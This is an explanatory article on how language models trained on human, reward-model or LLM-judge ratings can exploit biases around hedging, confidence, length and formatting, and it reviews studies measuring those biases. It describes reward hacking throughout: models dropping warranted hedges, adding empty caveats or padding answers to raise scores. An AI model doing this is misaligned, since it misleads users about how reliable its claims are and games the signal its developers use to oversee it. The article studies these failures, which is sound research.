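# How AI models exploit ratings of clarity and hedging when they are trained on them

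## What is rated, and how a rating becomes a training signal

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that build assistants from these models first train them on a very large body of text. A rater then scores the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The rater may be a person, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer (a reward model), or a general language model instructed to grade answers (an LLM judge).

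Some qualities of an answer are easy to check, such as whether code passes its tests, but others are not. Raters also respond to whether an answer sounds clear, balanced and suitably cautious, and they often have only the text to go on. A model in training can then raise its score by changing how its answers sound without making them better. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score (the proxy) rises while the quality it stands for (the target) stays the same or falls. This can remove warnings that readers need when raters dislike doubt, or add warnings that carry no information when a score sheet gives points for doubt.

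### Clarity, nuance and hedging

An answer is clear if its intended reader understands it and can use it. An explanation of a drug interaction that names the enzymes involved may be clear to a pharmacist but useless to the patient. Short sentences and bullet points make it look tidier to both. A rater who is neither has to guess whether the intended reader would understand the explanation and be able to use it.

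An answer is nuanced if it marks the distinctions that matter to the question, and which ones matter depends on the subject. OpenAI (2025) gives examples in the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. It approves of an answer on taxing the wealthy that sets out the case for and against. But it wants the model to simply answer yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and it lists as a violation a reply that opens by calling that question complex. The same opening would do no harm in the answer about taxes, and only someone who knows something about the subject can tell where it belongs.

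Hedges, such as "probably" or "I think", lower the speaker's commitment to a claim. Strengtheners, such as "certainly", raise it, and a plain statement has neither. Good hedging expresses as much doubt as the evidence warrants. For a language model, that evidence includes how reliably it recalls the fact in question. Wording alone doesn't show whether a hedge is appropriate, as another of OpenAI's examples from 2025 illustrates. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and a model without a calculating tool can usually supply one only from memory. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so OpenAI wanted the bare string and treated "If I remember correctly" in front of it as a minor fault. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so there OpenAI wanted it to admit uncertainty and point to a proper tool. It counted "I believe"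 before a wrong string as a violation, and the wrong string with no qualification as a worse one. A rater cannot tell the two situations apart by looking at the string without running the calculation.

Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and how often the claims made at that confidence are true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of many claims together, so a rater who sees only one answer can hardly observe it. Good hedging also takes more than calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every claim is calibrated, but it doesn't help readers decide which claims to check.

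### What the developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, includes the norm that Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also counts needless disclaimers and caveats as faults, and treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

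OpenAI's norms have changed more. The latest revision of its Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that it requires models to be transparent about what they know and do not know. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences. The 2025 text is therefore dated, but it is specific about needless caveats. In it, OpenAI told its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and to avoid "excessive hedging" such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

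Both companies have therefore rejected both failures in writing. But whether a response meets such a norm depends on how much the model knows, which a rater usually cannot see.

### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant what year a small lighthouse switched from oil to electric light. The developers ask the model this question a hundred times. Sixty answers give 1934, and the other forty are spread over 1933, 1935 and 1936. Suppose the developers have also checked many questions with this degree of agreement and found the majority answer right about 60% of the time. They need this check because a model can repeat the same mistake a hundred times, so agreement between samples is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

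Here are four answers the model might give:

- (a) A plain statement: "The lighthouse switched to electric light in 1934."
- (b) A specific hedge: "The lighthouse switched to electric light in the mid-1930s, probably in 1934, but I'm not sure of the exact year."
- (c) A blanket hedge: "The lighthouse switched to electric light in 1934. Historical records can vary, so it is always best to confirm important details with a reliable source."
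- (d) A vague answer: "The lighthouse switched to electric light during the wider modernisation of coastal navigation in the twentieth century."

The specific hedge is the best of these. A reader who only needs the decade can stop there, and a reader who is about to have a plaque engraved knows exactly what to look up. The plain statement passes off a 60% guess as settled fact. The blanket hedge makes the same firm claim and adds a caveat that would fit under almost any answer about the past, so it does not tell the reader that this particular date is shaky. The vague answer is almost certainly true, but it leaves the question unanswered. (If the assistant has a search tool, it should of course use it, and OpenAI's 2025 text encouraged tools for this purpose.)

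How firmly the specific hedge beats the plain statement depends on the cost of errors. In 2025 OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. So if 1934 is correct, the plain statement was the better answer after all. To compare the two before anyone knows, one has to put numbers on the ranking. Take 1 for confident and right, 0.8 for hedged and right, 0 for no answer, −0.3 for hedged and wrong, and −1 for confident and wrong. These values are invented, and readers can substitute their own. At a 60% chance of being right:

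plain statement: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20

specific hedge: 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36

With these values, the plain statement scores higher on average than the hedge once its chance of being right passes about 78%. Penalizing confident errors more heavily raises that threshold.

A rater with a minute to spend does not know the year and has not seen the hundred samples. The plain statement is short and answers the question. The specific hedge makes its writer seem less knowledgeable by comparison, and there is experimental evidence that raters mark hedged answers down. If her instructions tell her to reward caution, she may well pick the blanket hedge, which looks responsible and still supplies a date. The vague answer does well with a rater who deducts points for errors and gives few for information, because nobody will ever find an error in it.

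### From comparisons to a reward

Most training on human ratings starts from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three standard stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to score well with the reward model. Comparisons are popular because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

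The survey's running example is a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models, in which a user asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, opened with "As of my last update", and closed by advising the user to verify the answer because political positions can change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, very likely because the name was right. But the comparison, as the survey uses it, records only which answer the rater chose. The winning answer contains the correct name, a useful limit on its date and general advice to check, and this one comparison gives no way to tell which of them led to the choice.

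To turn such choices into a score, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1.1 gives the one with the higher reward about a 75% chance. Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The model is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change them. A high reward therefore does not show that an answer is good in any absolute sense.

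Liu and colleagues point out that in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of text features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the feature differences between preferred and rejected answers. Any feature that tends to appear in preferred answers can therefore gain weight. If caveats and correct names often appear together in those answers, the fitted reward may be higher for caveats alone. Comparisons between answers that differ only in the caveat would separate the two effects, but someone has to collect them deliberately.

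Comparisons also lose information when raters are careful. Suppose a rater looks up every date and applies OpenAI's 2025 ranking to the letter. Over many questions like the lighthouse one, the plain statement is right 60% of the time and wins; in the other 40% it is wrong and the specific hedge wins. A reward model that cannot tell these cases apart will fit a 60% chance of winning for the plain statement, which means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in its favour. A hurried rater who never looks up the date could make the gap wider. Yet on the values above the hedge was worth more, 0.36 against 0.20. The mismatch arises because the comparisons record which answer won but not by how much. On this scheme plain statements come out ahead as soon as they are right more than half the time, however serious the errors are. This case is invented, and raters who also record how strongly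 they prefer an answer would restore some of the missing information.

### From reward to behaviour

In the final stage the reward model's score becomes the objective for the assistant. The model in training is known as the policy, written π, and developers choose it to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, usually the one produced by fine-tuning on human-written answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimise for it.

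The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the reward model still sets the direction. The policy that exactly maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/τ). Suppose that the starting model gives the plain statement and the specific hedge equally often, that the reward gap is the 0.41 from above, and that τ is 0.1. The trained model will then give the plain statement about 58 times as often as the hedge, so a 60 to 40 split among raters produces a model that almost never hedges on such questions. Real training only approximates this optimum. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, takes small, restricted steps towards it, and developers can stop training early.

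Developers can also apply the same scores in other ways. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In best-of-n selection, the system generates n answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. If the model gives the plain statement 30% of the time and the specific hedge 70% of the time, and the plain statement always scores higher, then with n = 8 the user will see the plain statement about 94% of the time.

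Developers can also do without human comparisons by prompting an LLM judge to grade each answer and using the grade directly as the reward. The judge often uses a rubric, a list of written criteria with a weight for each, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets. Suppose a rubric for the lighthouse question gives two points for the year 1934 and one for acknowledging uncertainty. The plain statement gets two points and the specific hedge gets three. The blanket hedge also gets three unless the judge can tell a useful caveat from an empty one, and it is much easier to learn, because the model can append the same sentence to every answer. On a question where all hundred samples agree and are correct, the plain statement is the best answer, but it still scores one point less than the blanket hedge.

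## How raters respond to hedged and confident answers

Most of the evidence on how raters respond to hedging comes from three studies of language models from 2023 and 2024. Crowdworkers, a reward model and LLM judges in these studies tended to score hedged answers lower than plain ones, by amounts ranging from very small to very large. One small group of people, who could see the correct answers, almost entirely ignored hedges.

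### Crowdworkers and preference data

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how the tone of answers affects their scores. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write some answers "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if they did not know the topic, and others authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew it very well. The remaining answers had either no added instruction or one about using simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers then scored the 1,500 answers for overall quality, checked them for errors, and rated their assertiveness.

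Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertiveness raises the scores or good answers simply seem more assertive. The question about assertiveness asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and people may call an answer persuasive because it is good. The cautious instruction also changed the content of the answers, not just their tone. Under that instruction, one model replied to a question about making sloe gin that it didn't know much about sloe gin, and described how to make ordinary gin. Refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%. A rater who gives such answers a low score is not necessarily penalizing humility.

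Their results on factual errors are more telling. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers', leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

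The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones. The researchers found the reverse, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But they checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each kind of instruction, and their percentages correspond to roughly 6 faulty answers out of 48 in the cautious group and 14 out of 57 in the assertive one. With so few answers, the reversed order could be luck. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too wide for that. (The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased.)

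The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers had little time to do so. The job paid 60 pence for a pair of answers, and median earnings came to more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that the crowdworkers relied instead on a general impression of each answer, which influenced their search for errors. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also as less factual, although a claim doesn't become false because it appears under the wrong question. Factual errors also lowered the overall quality score far less than refusals did, so a model that guesses confidently would probably outscore one that declines to answer.

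Preference data collected for training show a much weaker pattern. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public datasets of comparisons for hedges and strengtheners. Three cover answers based on web searches, summaries, and synthetic instructions, and the fourth is Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Since each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time.

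Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters disliked uncertainty but did not favor certainty. This may overstate their dislike of uncertainty, because the comparisons did not control for content. Writers and models presumably hedge more when they know less, so some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse.

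### Reward models

The same researchers then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on those four datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". On average, plain openings scored 4.03, openings with a strengthener 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 between the plain and the hedged opening means the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. In the training data, texts with hedges lost about 53% of their comparisons. The reward model's penalty for hedging is therefore much larger than the slight tilt against hedges in the human data.

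The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, though. A single "perhaps" in a long summary has little to do with whether a rater likes it, whereas in this test the reward model scored only the opening of an answer, which stopped before naming a city. "I'm not sure" with nothing after it looks a lot like a refusal, so a reward model might reasonably score it low. The experiment therefore cannot show how the model would have weighed a hedge against a correct answer. The model also penalized strengtheners heavily, by 3.2 points, which doesn't fit the idea that it simply rewards confidence.

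*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with complete answers. It compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. It tested five reward models: the one from OpenAssistant, one that led a standard ranking at the time, and three close to the state of the art.

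The researchers argue that a sound reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. OpenAI gave the same order in 2025 but also included the option of not answering. All five models departed from this order by ranking wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it out fell by 22.6% on average.

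So the penalty also appears in models newer than those of 2023. It is unclear whether it is as severe as it was, because nobody has run the original test on the newer models, and a drop in accuracy can't be converted into a gap in reward. All five are also open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the private reward models behind commercial assistants may behave differently. But the bias doesn't seem to be limited to one old model or to half-finished sentences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar evidence from a 2025 experiment by Leng and colleagues, in which reward models gave higher scores to otherwise identical answers when a higher numerical confidence followed them.

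The newer reward models appear to have some information about when a hedge is appropriate, but a general bias against hedges apparently obscured it. Fein and colleagues located the direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it before the model computed its score. Every model then scored direct answers higher on the questions it had been getting right and hedged answers higher on those it had been getting wrong.

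Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should hedge less if the reward penalizes hedging. Zhou and colleagues asked successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to say how certain they were. The base model and the version fine-tuned on human instructions used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between their base and chat versions, although the chat version had gone through both instruction fine-tuning and RLHF.

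Hosking and colleagues report evidence in the same direction, which they call preliminary. At a given quality score, crowdworkers found the chat version of Llama 2 more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had learned from preference scores without this kind of reinforcement learning. However, these models differ in many other ways. The comparison within the GPT-3 family is cleaner, but outsiders cannot tell what else OpenAI changed between versions.

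### LLM judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedges and strengtheners affect the verdicts of LLM judges. In the first part, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect. The researchers took 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had GPT-4o insert a hedge or a strengthener into each without changing the rest, and checked the results by hand. The second part has 823 cases. In each, the judge is given an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response, but no reference, and has to choose the correct one.

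The table gives the results for GPT-4's correct answers in the first part, and for the second part:

| Judge | Accepts correct answer: plain | With strengthener | With hedge | Picks correct response: both plain | Hedge on the correct one only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
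| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

(The paper's main table shows GPT-4-turbo becoming more accurate on correct answers with hedges, and its text treats the model as an exception. But the columns for correct and incorrect answers appear to be swapped for this judge. The figures above are the ones that follow from the paper's separate results for each dataset.)

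Hedges made every judge less accurate in both parts, and strengtheners usually reduced accuracy somewhat too. The small Llama model rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, while Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points. The paper concludes that more capable judges are more robust. This is true on average but doesn't reliably predict how a particular judge will behave. GPT-4o lost 19 points with a reference answer and only 5 without one, while Llama-3-70B lost 3 with a reference and 16.5 without.

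The same bias looks like skill when the answers are wrong. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were unhedged and 87.2% when they had a hedge. The hedge added no information about the facts, but it made the judge more likely to reject any answer, whatever it contained. A developer who tested such a judge only on wrong answers would conclude that hedges improve it.

Some of these rejections are defensible. The researchers drew their hedges from phrases that models often produce, and about a fifth of the time the phrase was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely". When one of these appears next to a correct name, a strict judge could say that the model has declined to answer, or even denied the right answer. Such cases can't explain all of the 47-point drop, but a benchmark restricted to milder hedges such as "probably" might well have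 shown smaller effects.

EMBER also includes a test closer to how developers use judges. Llama-3-70B compared responses from two models and preferred the stronger model's response 58.6% of the time. When the researchers inserted hedges into the stronger model's responses, that fell to 22.8%, so anyone choosing between the models on this basis would have picked the weaker one. Warning the judge that such phrases might mislead it, or having it reason step by step first, reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it.

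EMBER's judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and later evidence on LLM judges is patchier than the evidence on reward models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested how making one of two candidate answers more assertive affects the verdict under different judging procedures. Under the baseline procedure, the change moved the probability of the verdict by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the judge. Under a procedure called SCoT, it moved by 0.08 to 0.14, which the paper attributes to rubric dimensions, such as fluency and authority, that score an assertive tone too highly. Under another called PBP, it moved by at most 0.02. A well-chosen procedure can apparently remove most of the effect, at least for this kind of manipulation.

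In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges for twelve biases, including assertiveness. They are a separate group from the one that searched the preference data. They counted only comparisons that a judge had got right before they altered the answers, to avoid mistaking ignorance for bias. Across the twelve biases together, they found significant effects that varied a great deal from judge to judge.

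*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples from simulated job interviews in which two Llama models scored sensible answers phrased as "I try to ..." only 1 or 2. These examples are weak evidence about hedging because "I try to" is hardly a hedge, and one of the models cited a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism of a one-sentence answer.

None of this later work suggests that judges have come to favour hedges without being instructed to. It is less clear whether the penalty has shrunk in the strongest judges of 2026. EMBER's results give some reason to expect it, but GPT-4o was among the most capable judges in that study and still rejected a quarter of the correct answers that contained hedges.

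### People with the answer in front of them

EMBER also gave the first task to nine people, who judged 100 answers each. Three saw the plain versions, three saw the versions with strengtheners and three saw the versions with hedges. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively. The paper concludes that human judges do not share the LLM judges' bias, which seems to contradict the findings on crowdworkers and preference data.

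But these people saw the reference answer and only had to say whether the model's answer agreed with it. Someone judging the lighthouse answers this way, shown "1934", would mark both the plain statement and the specific hedge as correct, and the hedge would hardly slow them down. Hosking's error-checkers, by contrast, had to find out the truth themselves. His quality raters, and many of the people behind the preference datasets, had to say how good an answer was or which of two they preferred. When raters have no reference answer, confidence is one of the few clues to accuracy they can see without effort.

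Raters are sometimes right to prefer confident answers. A rater who knows that 1934 is correct has good reason to score the plain statement slightly higher than a hedged one. The preference becomes a problem when raters apply it to answers they have not checked.

This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly by showing the same people the same answers with and without a reference. The studies also differ in that EMBER changed a phrase, while Hosking and colleagues changed the whole tone of an answer. In addition, three people per version could easily miss a small effect. A reference answer is evidently not enough on its own to keep hedges from affecting judgments, since Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o had one and still rejected correct answers because of a hedge. Presumably the people also understood that they were only judging whether an answer agreed with the reference.

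EMBER's human result is only partly reassuring for training. It suggests that people can ignore hedges when they have the facts and are asked a narrow question. But reward models usually learn from general preferences, given by raters who often have no reference answer.

### What readers do with a hedge

Raters stand in for the people who will use the answers, so it matters how hedges affect those people's decisions. Zhou and colleagues studied this with a game in the same 2024 paper. Each of the 25 participants saw 106 questions about the capitals of countries, chosen to be hard, along with the opening words of a reply by an AI agent called Marvin. For each question, they could rely on Marvin or say that they would look the answer up later.

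Readers relied on Marvin 89% of the time when he used a strengthener such as "I'm certain", 86% of the time when he made a plain statement, and about 10% of the time when he hedged. So they treated a plain statement as a confident one. When a model drops a warranted hedge, its readers go from checking nearly always to checking about one time in seven.

Models of that period seldom gave readers this warning unprompted. When Zhou and colleagues put ordinary multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, only about one answer in twenty contained any marker of certainty or doubt. When they asked the models to express their certainty, 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. (Guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so the strengtheners did carry some information.)

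In further versions of the game, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin's markers always matched his accuracy, participants soon learned to rely on nearly all his confident answers and almost none of his hedged ones, and they chose well in 97% of rounds.

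In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds and was perfectly calibrated after that. Participants chose well in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. In a third version, he hedged five correct answers instead. Participants did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Excess caution therefore did more harm in the short run, but the harm from overconfidence lasted longer. Each version had only 25 participants, all in the United States, and their scores did not affect their pay. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants as likely spammers, so the figures may overstate how well people learn.

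*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models put uncertainty into words, notes that confident speakers seem persuasive at first but lose credibility once they turn out to be wrong. Ordinary ratings miss this later loss because a rater who scores an answer and moves on to the next one usually never finds out that it was wrong. The answer then keeps the credit it got for sounding confident.

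How far these results hold outside English is uncertain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used a similar reliance task with native speakers of several languages and found overreliance across them. But the wording people are used to hearing from models varies by country. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's certainty markers were hedges, while in Mandarin 80% were strengtheners. Raters who are used to frequent hedging could therefore read "probably" as ordinary courtesy, even if other raters would take it as a serious warning.

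## How raters respond to signs of clarity and nuance

Without checking any facts, raters can see whether an answer sounds confident, how long it is, whether it has headings and bullet points, whether it uses technical terms, and how many sides of a question it mentions. In much of what people write, these features are correlated with quality, so raters and reward models have some reason to respond to them.

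### Why surface features track quality

Some features of an answer suggest clarity. People who write longer answers usually have more to say, a writer has to work out the steps of an explanation before dividing it into them, and fluent prose takes practice or revision. Other features suggest expertise or nuance. Doctors and engineers learn their field's vocabulary over years of training, so a layperson can't easily fake it. Someone who has studied a dispute can usually set out both sides, whereas a newcomer has often heard only one. An answer that touches on many aspects of a subject looks like the opening of a good survey article.

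Human writers need knowledge or effort to produce most signs of clarity and nuance, but a language model can turn a paragraph into a list, or swap plain words for technical ones, without knowing more about the subject. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) likewise points out that a model in training can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content.

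How well a feature tracks quality also depends on the question and on who is asking. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few features that people can name. They then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 points higher.

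Balance had no such consistent effect. In PRISM, a neutral and formal tone was associated with a gain of 9 points and definitive opinions with a loss of 8, but declining to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic was associated with a loss of 14. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers were associated with a gain of 8 points. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that made the recommendation depend on the user's circumstances were associated with a gain of 1. These are correlations, but as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, where correctness might have outweighed everything else.

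### Length

Researchers studied length first. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback came from longer answers. They trained models on three sets of comparisons: answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack), and synthetic conversations (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They then grouped answers by length and compared the rewards within each group before and after training. Gains at the same length made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

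Next they discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Another method took the longest of eight answers from the starting model. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight, no training |
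|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone reproduced nearly all of the measured gain. But the judges were language models imitating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour length themselves. Length also cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while answers chosen as the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point, discouraged repetitive padding, so the model could only write more by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Rewarding length may therefore really have improved the answers somewhat. Even so, the reward models performed poorly,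 since they had learned from roughly 20,000 to 100,000 comparisons and did little or no better than a reward for length alone.

In the comparisons, raters preferred longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones. But when Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons for length, the reward model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also found a strong correlation between length and reward in 4,000 answers. They describe length as a confounder because it is correlated with the qualities people want and is much easier for a reward model to learn than those qualities.

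Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times that length. The old OpenAssistant model picked the correct answer more often when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Correcting for length can also push the model being trained towards another surface feature, since these features correlate with one another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty on length made a model's answers more overconfident.

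It is not clear that people still favour length. In the human comparisons from LMArena that Zhang and colleagues examined, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. But Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers about 50,000 human votes on 51 models up to June 2026, found that winning answers were slightly more concise. Once Prolific controlled for the overall strength of each model, an increase of one standard deviation in relative verbosity multiplied the odds of winning by 0.96, while the same increase in how well the model achieved the user's goal multiplied them by 1.28. Prolific recruits people for studies like this one, so it has an interest in showing that they judge well. It also relied on language models to score the conversations. Still, the result is plausible, because an extra paragraph from a weak model in 2023 may often have contained something the shorter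 answer lacked, whereas current models rarely write too little.

Prolific also asked its participants to choose an overall winner and to rate task performance, communication, interaction and trust separately. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in these five ratings. Similarly, Hosking's crowdworkers gave irrelevant answers lower scores for accuracy. A separate score for clarity would therefore probably depend largely on how much the rater liked the answer.

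### Formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because researchers can remove it without changing the words. Zhang and colleagues removed the bold type from answers that contained it and asked seven automated raters to choose between the two versions. They did the same with lists and several other patterns, using 200 pairs for each. A rater with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose bold 89.5% of the time and lists 75.75%. Five of the other six raters also chose bold in at least 77% of pairs, while their results for lists ranged from no preference to choosing the list 93.5% of the time.

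A reward model can pick up such a preference from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the model chose lists 77.5% of the time. With 0.7% of comparisons favouring bold, the preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%. The answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, which presumably made the preference unusually easy to learn, since answers in ordinary comparisons differ in other ways too.

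### Rewriting an answer twice

Removing jargon or vagueness from an answer requires rewriting it, whereas bold type can be removed without changing the words. A language model that does the rewriting changes other things as well. For example, it might correct typos while making an answer more technical. If the reward then goes up, either change could be responsible.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The language model first adds the feature, and then rewrites its own rewrite to take the feature out again. The researchers compare these two rewrites and ignore the original. Both are now free of typos, so the correction cancels out. If y is the original answer, R the reward, and Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) are rewrites with and without the feature, the estimated effect is the average of

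R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of answers and then changed it back, the rewards did not return to their original values, because the rewrites had side effects. They prove that comparing the two rewrites gives an unbiased estimate of a feature's effect on the reward under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward separately from the feature. If the model fixes typos only when making an answer more technical, the effect of those fixes doesn't cancel out.

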